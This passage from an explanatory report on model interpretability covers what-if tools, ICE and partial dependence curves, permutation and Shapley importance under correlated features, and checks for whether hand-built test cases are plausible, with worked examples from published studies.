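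Some features are computed from others, so editing one by hand can make a test case inconsistent. For example, a model might receive height, weight and BMI. A patient who is 175 cm tall and weighs 98 kg has a BMI of 32.0. If the tester lowers the weight to 85 kg but leaves the BMI unchanged, the new weight implies a BMI of 27.8 while the record still lists 32.0. The safe procedure is to edit the original measurements and rerun the code that computes everything else. The same applies to totals, differences, averages over past visits and values that the system rescales before the model receives them. An auditor may deliberately change one feature without the other to find out whether the model relies on weight or on BMI, but should describe the result as a fact about the model only.

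The last step after each run is to write down the model version, the base record, the edited values and both scores. The What-If Tool lists all the runs for a record on the screen, but PAIR notes that users can't save this list outside the tool.

### Changing values together

In Perer's example, the tester lowered BMI and glucose at the same time, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.45. To tell which change mattered, the tester would need two more cases, one lowering only BMI and one lowering only glucose. The middle two scores in this table are made up.

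| Case | BMI | Glucose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 22 | 160 | 0.95 |
| Only BMI changed | 20 | 160 | 0.90 |
| Only glucose changed | 22 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Both changed | 20 | 140 | 0.45 |

With these numbers, the change in BMI alone lowers the score by 0.05 and the change in glucose alone lowers it by 0.35. Together they lower it by 0.50, which is 0.10 more than the sum. The extra part is the interaction between the two features:

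f(both) − f(BMI only) − f(glucose only) + f(base) = 0.45 − 0.90 − 0.60 + 0.95 = −0.10

Because of the interaction, the measured contribution of glucose depends on the order of the changes. Changing glucose lowered the score by 0.35 when the tester did it first and by 0.45 when the tester did it second.

Each feature tested at two values doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten features takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. A computer can do that in moments, but nobody will read the results one by one. Changing each feature alone, then testing whichever of the 45 possible pairs somebody has a reason to suspect, is more practical.

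Another reason to change values together is that they often change together in real life. Someone who loses 15 kg will often have lower blood pressure too, so changing only the weight in a case may not answer a question about weight loss.

### Prospector

Prospector, the interface from 2016 that Krause and colleagues describe, puts this procedure on one screen for a model of disease risk. The analyst selects a patient and gets a scrollable list of features, each drawn as a horizontal bar. The colour at each point along the bar indicates the predicted risk at that value, and a round label marks the patient's own value. Because of the colours, the analyst can see roughly what an edit would do before making it. Dragging the label changes the value, and the prediction updates immediately. (If Prospector knows that some values are impossible, it greys them out.)

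Health records can have hundreds of features, so Prospector lets the analyst sort them by the model's own feature weights, if the model has them, or by how much each feature matters for this patient. Another option, "impactful changes", adds a white label to each bar at a suggested new value and puts the changes that affect the prediction most at the top. For a high-risk patient, this gives the analyst a list of edits that would lower the score.

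*Interacting with predictions* (2016), the main paper on Prospector, calls this approach localized inspection. It is quick, and it works with any model because it only needs inputs and outputs. But the suggestions show what would change the model's score, not how to treat the patient, for the same reason that Jane should not have stopped taking her blood-pressure drugs. Each suggestion also changes only one feature and holds the patient's other features fixed.

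Wexler and colleagues criticise Prospector for relying on independent features, and present their What-If Tool as better suited to correlated ones. This is fair for grouping records, since the tool makes it easy to look at combinations such as sex and race. But when a user changes one value in its editor, every other feature stays the same, so the tool has the same weakness as Prospector for building cases.

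### The What-If Tool and the census example

Google's What-If Tool needs a trained model, or two for comparison, and a sample of records. On an ordinary laptop of the time, it could load about 100,000 records with 10 to 100 features each. The user then works through these steps:

1. Click on one of the dots in the main chart, each of which is a record. A panel lists its feature values.
2. Click on a value and type a new one, or delete it. A button duplicates the record first, so that the original stays available for comparison.
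3. Press "Predict". The tool runs the model again and shows the new score with the size and direction of the change. If the user has edited several records, it runs them all.
4. Press the revert button, then "Predict" again, to return to the original.

Users can misread the chart between steps 2 and 3. Until they press "Predict", it shows an edited record as a grey dot at a score of 0, which means there is no prediction yet, not that the risk is zero.

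Wexler and colleagues demonstrated the tool with US census records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They loaded 500 test records and picked a person with a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of $3,411. The linear model classified this person as high-income, but the neural network gave a score of only 0.336. When they raised the capital gain to $20,000, the network's score rose to 0.991 and the two models agreed.

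This result is unsurprising, because people with large investments tend to have high incomes. The researchers then used another function of the tool to find the most similar person whom the model put in the high-income class. This person was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had a capital gain of $0, even though raising the gain had moved the first person into that class.

The network's score is higher at a capital gain of zero than at a few thousand dollars, and rises again for large gains, because of the data it was trained on. About 90% of the records have a capital gain of zero, including those of many people with high incomes, so a zero is weak evidence of income. The network learned to treat a small gain as a sign of lower income and a large gain as a sign of high income. A linear model can't learn this pattern from the raw number because it gives capital gain one fixed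 weight, so its score can only go steadily up or steadily down as the gain increases.

The similar record alone could not have established this, because it also differed in age and working hours, and the extra hours might have been the cause. A sweep settles it by varying the original person's capital gain across its range while keeping everything else fixed. The tool draws this as a chart, and the neural network's line had the dip.

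A sweep can also miss such a dip. By default, the What-If Tool tries ten equally spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Capital gains run from 0 to about 100,000, so the default values are some 11,000 apart and a dip at 3,411 would fall between the first two. Users can set a narrower range, which is a good idea for a feature with a long tail. The scikit-learn function described in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* chooses its sweep values from the data and returns them with the results, so the analyst can look at them directly.

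### What counts as the nearest record

To find the most similar record, the What-If Tool needs a measure of distance between two records a and b. The default is

d(a, b) = Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ| / sⱼ + Σ mₖ

The first sum runs over the numeric features, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j in the loaded data. Dividing by sⱼ puts years and dollars on a common scale. The second sum runs over the categorical features on which the two records differ, and mₖ is the probability that two randomly chosen records have the same value for feature k.

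This measure adds more distance for some differences than for others. If a dataset is half men and half women, a difference in sex adds 0.5. If it has ten equally common occupations, a difference in occupation adds only 0.1, however unlike the two jobs are. If 95% of people have one value of a feature and 5% have another, a difference adds 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91.

The distance measure probably contributed to the surprising result in the census example. A few very large capital gains raise the standard deviation, which reduces how much any difference in gain adds to the distance. If the standard deviations were $7,000 for capital gain and 14 years for age, going from a gain of $3,411 to zero would add 0.49 to the distance, about as much as a seven-year difference in age. And because nine in ten records have a gain of zero, so do most candidates for the nearest record.

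Users can instead choose the square root of the sum of squared differences. Under the default, a record that differs by two standard deviations in one feature and a record that differs by one standard deviation in each of two features are equally far away. Under the alternative, their distances are 2 and about 1.41, so the tool ranks the record with several small differences as nearer than the one with a single large difference. Neither choice is correct in general, so it is worth checking whether the nearest record changes with the measure.

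### Real neighbours and optimised counterfactuals

Wexler and colleagues call the nearest record in the other class a counterfactual. Many people use that word for something else, a case that a program constructs by searching for the smallest change to x that gives the desired prediction:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here t is the decision threshold. The user can limit the range of input values. Gathani and colleagues describe a tool in *PRAXA* that lets a rejected applicant to a graduate programme restrict test scores and grades to realistic ranges, then searches for the nearest values that change the prediction to "admitted". Another tool looks for ways to get a loan approved while keeping the amount between $25,000 and $40,000.

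*PRAXA* puts both sorts of counterfactual under goal seek, because in both the user names an outcome and the system looks for inputs that produce it. The What-If Tool, however, searches only the records that the user has loaded, so it returns a real person, and a tester can check the model's prediction against that person's recorded income. But in a sample of 500, the nearest person may not be very near and may differ in many features at once.

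An optimised counterfactual can be closer than the nearest real record with the desired prediction. If the program is free to choose any values, its best answer is never farther away, because that record is one of the candidates. It can also leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read. However, nothing in the formula requires x′ to be a possible person. The search may also find a place where the model is wrong, since a mistaken score over the threshold meets the requirement as well as a correct one. An answer that barely reaches the threshold is fragile, because a slight further change can reverse the decision.

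It therefore makes sense to treat an optimised counterfactual as a new base case and vary the values around it. Gathani and colleagues describe this two-step procedure in *PRAXA*. They found that none of the tools in their collection supported it as a single process, so users had to copy the values across by hand.

### From one record to a whole dataset

The sweep in the census example followed one person. Doing the same for every record shows whether the pattern is general. Write cᵢ for all the features of record i except the one under study, and f(v, cᵢ) for the model's prediction when that feature has the value v. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve of record i is

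ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ)

as v moves through the feature's range. The partial dependence at v is the average of all N curves at that point:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, cᵢ)

Perer's slides give an example with eight toy patients. With every patient's BMI set to 30 and everything else unchanged, the model predicts that seven of the eight are sick, so the partial dependence at a BMI of 30 is 7/8. Repeating this at 15, 20, 25 and 35 would give the rest of the curve. The What-If Tool's names can be confusing, because it calls the sweep of a single record, which is an ICE curve, a "partial dependence plot" and the average a "global partial dependence plot".

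Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves because the average can hide what the model does. They simulated 1,000 observations from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

in which X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. When X₃ is negative, the last term before the noise vanishes and Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. When X₃ is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. Leaving out the small contribution of X₁, the curves look like this:

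| Records | X₂ = −0.8 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 0.8 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ below 0 (half of them) | 4 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| X₃ at or above 0 (the other half) | −4 | 0 | 4 | +5 |
| Average of all records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers fitted a boosted-tree model to the data without giving it the formula. Its partial dependence on X₂ was almost flat, so a reader of that chart would conclude that X₂ hardly matters. The ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling, both close to straight lines.

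The average may be more misleading when the groups are unequal, because it is no longer flat and so looks informative. If 70% of the records had X₃ at or above zero, the average slope would be 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2. The chart would show a gentle rise, although no record has a slope near 2.

Goldstein and colleagues found something similar in real data when they modelled diabetes risk in 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had the disease. On average, predicted risk rose with the thickness of the skin fold on the upper arm, a proxy for obesity. But for many people with thick skin folds, predicted risk stayed flat as the thickness varied, and for others it rose much more than the average.

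### Reading a bundle of curves

With hundreds of curves on one chart, differences in height can hide differences in shape. Goldstein and colleagues suggest centring the curves by subtracting each one's value at a chosen starting point, usually the lowest value of the feature. All the curves then start from zero, and any spread further along comes from differences in how the model uses the feature. If the centred curves lie on top of one another, the feature doesn't interact with the others in the model, and the average curve describes every case.

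Another version plots the slope of each curve instead of its height, which shows where in the range an interaction happens. In the simulation, the slopes for X₃ differed only between about −0.025 and 0.025, which is correct because the formula changes only at zero. Colouring the curves by another feature can then suggest whether that feature is part of the interaction. Marking the record's real value with a dot on each curve also helps, because every other point is hypothetical.

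The paper applies these methods to a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Its model predicted each person's score on a depression scale after 15 weeks. Switching everyone's treatment from therapy to the drug in the model's input made almost no difference to the average prediction. For individuals, the predicted change ranged from 3 points better to 3 points worse, nearly 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted that married people would do better with therapy and unmarried people with the drug.

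A flexible model with 37 other features and only 156 people could produce such a spread by chance. Goldstein and colleagues checked this with a visual test called a lineup. They simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted the same kind of model to each, and mixed the 19 resulting charts with the real one. If the effect were also uniform in the real data, a viewer would pick out the real chart only one time in 20. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real chart clearly identifiable, which is evidence at the 5% level that the effect varies. In the same test for the acidity of white wine and its quality rating, the real chart was easy to confuse with another, and they called the evidence modest. The test concerns whether any interaction exists, so it gives less support to the specific claim about marriage.

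### Interfaces written by language models

A tester can now ask a language model to write a what-if interface for a particular dataset and question. In their 2026 study, Gathani and colleagues tried this with three models, giving each one 150 of their questions. The code failed to produce a working interface in 20.7% of cases for GPT-5, 44.7% for GPT-4o and 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The bigger problem was that many of the working interfaces misrepresented the question. Depending on the model, between 35.5% and 81.9% of them got at least one of its six parts wrong. When the question had a goal, such as maximising sales, the worst model misrepresented that goal 77.5% of the time. In one example, the question was how much two kinds of advertising would have to grow for predicted sales to pass $950,000 in weeks when a third kind was low. GPT-5's interface, which had sliders and a chart, gave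 a maximum of $933,027, so the target appeared out of reach. But the code had trained the sales model on all weeks, not just those when the third kind was low, and had tried only increases that barely changed the prediction. A correct analysis reached $1,253,612.

The researchers also tested a two-stage method. The language model first writes a short specification, in a format based on PRAXA, that states details such as the subset, goal and limits. A fixed program then turns the specification into an interface. Of 1,215 specifications from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 52.42% were correct at the first attempt, and 80.42% were correct after the researchers classified the errors and prompted the models to repair them. The results show that people can find and correct the mistakes by reading a few named fields instead of a whole program. They don't show that the two-stage method makes fewer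 mistakes, because the two experiments used different samples and scoring. When asked whether a specification contained an error, the language models were right only 64% of the time.

All of these language models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones probably do better. Checking a generated interface still takes only a minute, by sending one edited record directly to the model and comparing its score with the one the interface shows.

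### Tools that people still maintain

The What-If Tool is the best known of these interfaces, but its development has largely stopped. Version 1.8.1, which RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates to October 2021, was still the newest version on the download page, PyPI's *witwidget*, in November 2026.

Google's later Learning Interpretability Tool, which began with language models, lets users edit an example by hand or generate variants automatically. The project page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes it as under active development by a small team, but the download site SourceForge (2024) lists only a minor update since version 1.3 in October 2024. LIT is also a weaker choice for patient records. PAIR calls its support for tabular data preliminary and refers people with general-purpose models to the What-If Tool.

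For ICE curves and partial dependence, the safest option is scikit-learn, whose developers added capabilities and fixed many bugs in version 1.8. *PDPilot*, a newer interface, ranks, filters and clusters these charts, which helps when a model has too many features to inspect individually. A tester can edit a single record without either tool, using a few lines of code to copy a row, change a value and call the model's prediction function.

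## How impossible combinations mislead

When a user raises a patient's weight with a slider, the blood pressure stays the same. Partial dependence makes this kind of change to every record in a dataset, which breaks the link between weight and blood pressure, so many of the records it sends to the model describe patients who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. A test that assigns pregnancy status at random makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so its scores for pregnant men mostly reflect how the algorithm extrapolates.

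Features calculated from other features, such as BMI, have the same problem. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) has an example from astronomy, a light density calculated from an image's brightness, width and length.

### Permutation importance

Much of the evidence on this problem concerns permutation importance, a score for how much a model relies on a feature. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records, runs the model again and measures how much worse the predictions get:

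importance of feature j = average of L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here x̃ᵢ is record i with a shuffled value for feature j, and L measures error, such as the squared difference between label and prediction. If the average squared error is 0.10 with the real glucose values and 0.16 after shuffling, glucose has an importance of 0.06.

Every shuffled record is a hypothetical input that keeps its old label. The label may no longer fit the record, but this is deliberate, because the shuffle is meant to break the link between the feature and the outcome. As a side effect, it also breaks the feature's links with all the other features. Hooker and Mentch object to partial dependence and ICE curves because they break these links too.

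### Ten features, two of them correlated

Nobody can tell whether an importance score is right without knowing the true answer, so Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All ten features were independent in one version, while x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. The researchers drew 2,000 observations, fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

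Based on the coefficients, x₁₀ should rank first and x₉ second, with x₁ to x₅ tied for third. All three models gave this order when the features were independent. With the correlation, the forests and the neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although its coefficient is larger. The linear models still gave the right order.

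Linear models avoid this problem because the effect of changing x₁ does not depend on x₂. Replacing x₁ with x₁′ changes the prediction by β₁(x₁′ − x₁), where β₁ is the fitted coefficient. Averaged over all shuffles, the squared change is 2β₁² times the variance of x₁. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of about 0.167, however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The true relationship was also linear, so the fitted plane was correct even in the corners of the chart where there was no training data.

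More data reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In another run, Hooker and Mentch gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 0.8, which should have ranked them below x₃, x₄ and x₅, and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 observations. The excess importance disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two features still ranked too high, even though they moved down as the sample grew.

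### How forests and neural networks go wrong

A second simulation shows where the excess comes from. The outcome was y = x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect, but the two features again had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained on 200 points and repeated the simulation 100 times. On a chart of x₁ against x₂, the data lie along the diagonal and leave two corners nearly empty, while the shuffled records fill the whole square.

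A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the chart into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Suppose a record has both features at 0.9 and the shuffle changes x₂ to 0.1. The new point is in the empty bottom-right corner, so the rectangle containing it must extend to where there is data. In some trees it extends up to cases where both features are high, and the tree predicts about 0.9, while in others it extends left to cases where both are low, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If the trees are evenly split, the forest predicts about 0.5, although the true value is still 0.9. The error rises, which makes x₂ look important even though it should not affect the prediction.

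This explains why an irrelevant feature looks important, but not why both correlated features gained importance in the first simulation, where each had a real effect. Hooker and Mentch add that the trees split more often on a pair of features with a strong joint signal, which makes the forest more responsive to both.

The neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, their predictions agreed along the diagonal and disagreed more and more towards the empty corners. A shuffled record therefore gets a prediction with a large random error, which could change from too high to too low if the network were retrained. This error raises the loss and makes the feature look important.

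Later work on larger networks suggests that disagreement between retrained models doesn't always grow with distance from the training data, so an analyst can't rely on it to measure how far away an input lies. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get stranger, and the constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces extrapolation to the lack of training data beyond the edge of the training set, where the network continues whatever straight slope or flat line it had at the edge. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested groups of networks that predict the energy of atoms, and found that their disagreement sometimes levelled off or even fell under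 extreme compression. Disagreement is still a good warning sign, but retrained models may agree on a very strange input even when their predictions are unreliable.

Individual (ICE) curves have the same problem. In the second simulation, they followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data but could depart from it widely elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the part of each curve supported by data can be strongly misleading. At x₂ = 0.1 the average would include only records with a low x₁, and at x₂ = 0.9 only records with a high x₁, so the averaged curve would rise steeply with x₂ even if the model ignored x₂.

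### Bicycle rentals

The same pattern may appear in real data, where it is harder to tell which answer is right. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They compared ordinary permutation importance with a version that shuffles a feature, trains a new forest on the shuffled data, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new forest can learn to ignore the shuffled column, so it doesn't have to extrapolate.

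Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature was important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. Someone who used the ordinary scores to shortlist features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed the later analysis.

The first forest may still have relied heavily on temperature. The season and the other weather readings presumably contain much of the same information, so a new forest could do well without temperature. Training a new forest measures how much accuracy would be lost if nobody recorded the temperature, while the other method measures how much the first forest's accuracy depends on its temperature input.

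### The case for staying within the data

People who object to impossible inputs see the model's answers to them as artefacts. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". Their argument concerns Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the case's feature values one at a time, which changes the expected prediction at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

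A program has to fill in the values that are still hidden. It can draw them from any record, which breaks the links between features, or keep those links by drawing only from records that resemble the part already revealed.

Frye and colleagues compared the two methods on made-up data with a known explanation. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden switch that was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five readings showed the opposite of the other 15. A model learned to find the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest values to the five contradictory readings. When the program broke the links between features, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. They failed because the program filled gaps with readings from a random case, which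 mixed zeros with ones and created new outliers. Keeping the links produced far fewer errors.

They also trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero when the calculation broke the links between features, but hardly changed when it kept them. A company could therefore present a model as blind to sex even though its decisions were nearly the same as before.

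*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also warns that someone who controls a model can change the explanations of its decisions about real people, without changing the decisions themselves, by altering only the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### The case for going outside it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend breaking the links between inputs. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. An experimenter finds out what one input does by setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged.

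In one example, two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores the second. When both features are 1, the model predicts 1. Its average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Step | Links kept | Links broken |
|---|---|---|
| Change when x₂ is revealed first | from 0.5 to 1 | none |
| Change when x₂ is revealed second | none | none |
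| Credit for x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Credit for x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An attribution method that preserves the correlations between features can give half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. This kind of method gave credit to BMI, which the model did not use, because BMI is correlated with features it did use.

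Staying within the data can also make it impossible to tell models apart. A second model, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, would give the same answer as f for every real case in Janzing's example, so explanations based only on real combinations must be the same for both. Only an impossible input, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, separates f from g, and the difference matters once one of the two sensors fails. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) has a similar example in which x₃ always equals x₁, so x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ describe the model equally well on the data.

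However, a trained model has no formula as simple as f. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the problem is underspecified, and a model trained with another random seed may give another answer when the two differ.

### Which purposes favour which side

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, accept that testing a model on inputs outside the data gives extra insight for debugging and robustness checks. But they think that for most other purposes, people want to know how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent. They compare asking a model to extrapolate with asking an unschooled five-year-old about algebraic topology.

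The split by purpose is basically right, though it takes a few more cases to be useful.

| Purpose | Break the links? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in software | yes | typing errors and failed sensors produce such records |
| Security | yes | an attacker can submit any values |
| Telling a refused applicant what drove one bank's score | yes | only features that the model uses can change the score |
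| Preparing for a population in which the features come apart | yes, with caution | the new combinations will occur, but nobody has outcomes for them |
| Looking for genes or other markers of disease | no | correlated features are all candidates |
| Checking whether decisions differ between men and women | no | the model can infer sex from other features |
| Deciding which measurement to stop collecting | no, retrain without it | the other features may make up for the loss |

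Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give an example relevant to changed populations. Suppose a model adds two features with equal weights, and in the training data one is nearly always high when the other is low. Their sum barely varies, so a method that divides up the variation in the predictions gives both features an importance near zero. If someone later controls the two features independently, each will affect the prediction with its full weight, and an analyst who had tested only realistic combinations would have had no warning of this.

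In the search for markers, the choice of training method can also help. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment favoured keeping the correlations between genes, but they got a similar benefit from a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, even when they broke the correlations to explain it. The linear model took seconds to fit, while one preparatory step for the approach that keeps the correlations took six hours on a laptop.

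*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they used. At least four versions share the name, and a reader can't tell from a bar chart of the values whether a feature gets credit because the model uses it or because it resembles one the model uses.

### Restricted shuffling

If unrestricted shuffling creates impossible records, a natural remedy is to shuffle within limits. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, tested several ways to do so. Their main method has four steps:

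1. Convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature under study from all the others, and record the part that the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle only these leftover parts among the records and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original scale.

A tall patient then gets another weight that is plausible for a tall person. The new records are guaranteed to follow the same distribution as the old ones, but only if the bell-shaped scale captures all the dependence between features, which statisticians call a Gaussian copula. The rule that men are never pregnant does not fit that assumption well.

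They reran the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 observations and 50 repetitions. Ordinary shuffling again inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ in the random forest, but hardly did so in the neural network. This differs from the 2019 result, perhaps because the new networks fitted almost perfectly, explaining about 99% of the variation in fresh data. A network that has learned nearly the true plane may well extend it correctly. Whether neural networks fail therefore seems to depend on how they are trained, while the forest failed in both studies.

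With restricted shuffling, the linear model and the network came close to the importances that Borgonovo and colleagues consider correct, while the forest was more erratic. But Hooker and Mentch used a different benchmark, so the old dispute is now about which benchmark to use. Borgonovo and colleagues count only the information that a feature adds to the others, so at a correlation of 0.9 their correct importance for x₁ is 0.033 rather than 0.167. By that standard, x₁ ranks below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large, and even the 2019 linear regression overestimated the importance of x₁ about fivefold.

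The results for Boston house prices are more striking. The data cover 506 areas, and the best of three models was a linear regression that also multiplied features together in pairs. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the model's average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so with that feature shuffled, the model did much worse than guessing the average price every time. With restricted shuffling, the error rose by only 0.72, and the feature dropped from most important to minor.

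Shapley values for the same model were just as extreme. For one area with a predicted price of 6.0, the property-tax feature got a value of 448, because the calculation had used impossible areas with predicted prices as low as −1,000. Linear models were unaffected in the 2019 simulation, but this one multiplied features, and an impossible pair of values can have an enormous product. The forest's scores on these data changed much less.

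Some restrictions failed. A second method, which replaces a feature with artificial copies called knockoffs, still gave the zoning feature an importance of 54. An index that Borgonovo and colleagues built from small local changes was far from their ground truth in the ten-feature test and produced the wrong ranking.

Zhu and Apley object to restricted shuffling in principle. In a linear model with two correlated features, it gives the first feature an importance proportional to β₁²(1 − ρ²), where β₁ is the feature's coefficient and ρ is the correlation. The importance falls to 19% of its uncorrelated value at ρ = 0.9 and to 2% at ρ = 0.99, although the model uses the feature in the same way. Two strongly correlated features can therefore both look useless even when the model depends on them. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and prefer it to extrapolation, while Zhu and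 Apley think the two problems are equally serious. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already noted that restricting the shuffle changes what the score means.

Zhu and Apley's method adds up the effects of many small changes made close to real records. Its results mostly agreed with those of ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to the truth when the model extrapolated poorly. It also took far less computing time.

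Software for the restricted methods has improved. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a package for the statistical language R that offers both kinds of shuffling and several ways to generate the restricted values. The fastest assumes that features have bell-shaped distributions and can't handle categories, while the more flexible ones take longer. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds confidence intervals, which existing packages lacked, for Shapley values that keep the links between features. More realistic inputs don't guarantee better decisions, though. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of explanations for human analysts, found that these Shapley values made the analysts more confident but no more accurate.

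A precaution that takes less work is to look for correlated features first and treat them as a group, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends. In the ten-feature simulation, an analyst could shuffle x₁ and x₂ together, so that each record receives both values from the same donor. Every pair of values would then come from a real record, and every full combination would be realistic because the other eight features are independent of the pair. The score would not separate the importance of x₁ from that of x₂, but the data contain little information about that division when two features nearly always move together.

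## Checking that a case is plausible

Shuffling correlated features as a group keeps their values consistent because they come from the same real record. A tester who builds a case by hand has no such record to copy from, so they have to check whether the invented values fit together. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since they remove obvious mistakes before anyone spends time on the rest.

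A tester may want to know whether a hypothetical patient could exist, or whether the training data contained anyone similar. The answers can differ. For example, a 45-year-old is an ordinary person but differs greatly from every record in a dataset drawn from a children's ward and a geriatric clinic. Most automatic checks only measure similarity to the data.

### Hard rules

A hard rule forbids a value or a combination of values. For example, a patient's diastolic blood pressure can't be higher than the systolic, and the BMI has to match the height and weight. Rules take almost no time to run, and when a case fails one, the tester knows exactly what is wrong. Krause and colleagues show that Prospector greys out impossible values on its sliders. If an analyst drags a slider to one of them, it snaps back to the last possible value.

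Rules catch only the contradictions that somebody thought to write down. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and nobody will write a rule for each. A rule can also be too strict, like one that rejects men with a history of postnatal depression. Running the rules on the real records first exposes this problem, because a real record that breaks a rule means there is an error in the rule or the record.

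### Distance to the nearest records

A program can also measure how far the invented case is from the closest real ones. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a common version of this check in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They put the features on the same scale, added up the differences between the invented case and each training record, and averaged the totals for the five nearest records.

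The distance from an invented patient to the nearest record means little until the tester also calculates it for held-out patients. If 99% of held-out patients are within 2.4 of their nearest records and the invented patient is at 3.1, the invented patient is unusually far from any record.

Checking that a case is close to a real record can miss an obvious contradiction when the record has many features. If a tester changes only the sex in a pregnant woman's record of 300 features, the new record describes a pregnant man but is still very close to the real one.

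Distance to the nearest records also makes people in sparse regions look less plausible than they are. A 95-year-old may be far from the nearest records simply because the data include few people of that age. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how crowded the data are around the case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A value of 1 means equally crowded, and higher values mean that the case is more isolated than its neighbours. *ACE* (2025), which presents a method of searching for counterfactuals, discards candidates with a value of 1.5 or more.

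### Mahalanobis distance and other scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the centre of the data, taking correlations into account. Suppose two features are standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The squared distance is

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both features are bell-shaped and jointly so, 99% of real cases have a D² below 9.2. The table uses ρ = 0.9.

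| Case (x₁, x₂) | Calculation | D² | Real cases farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
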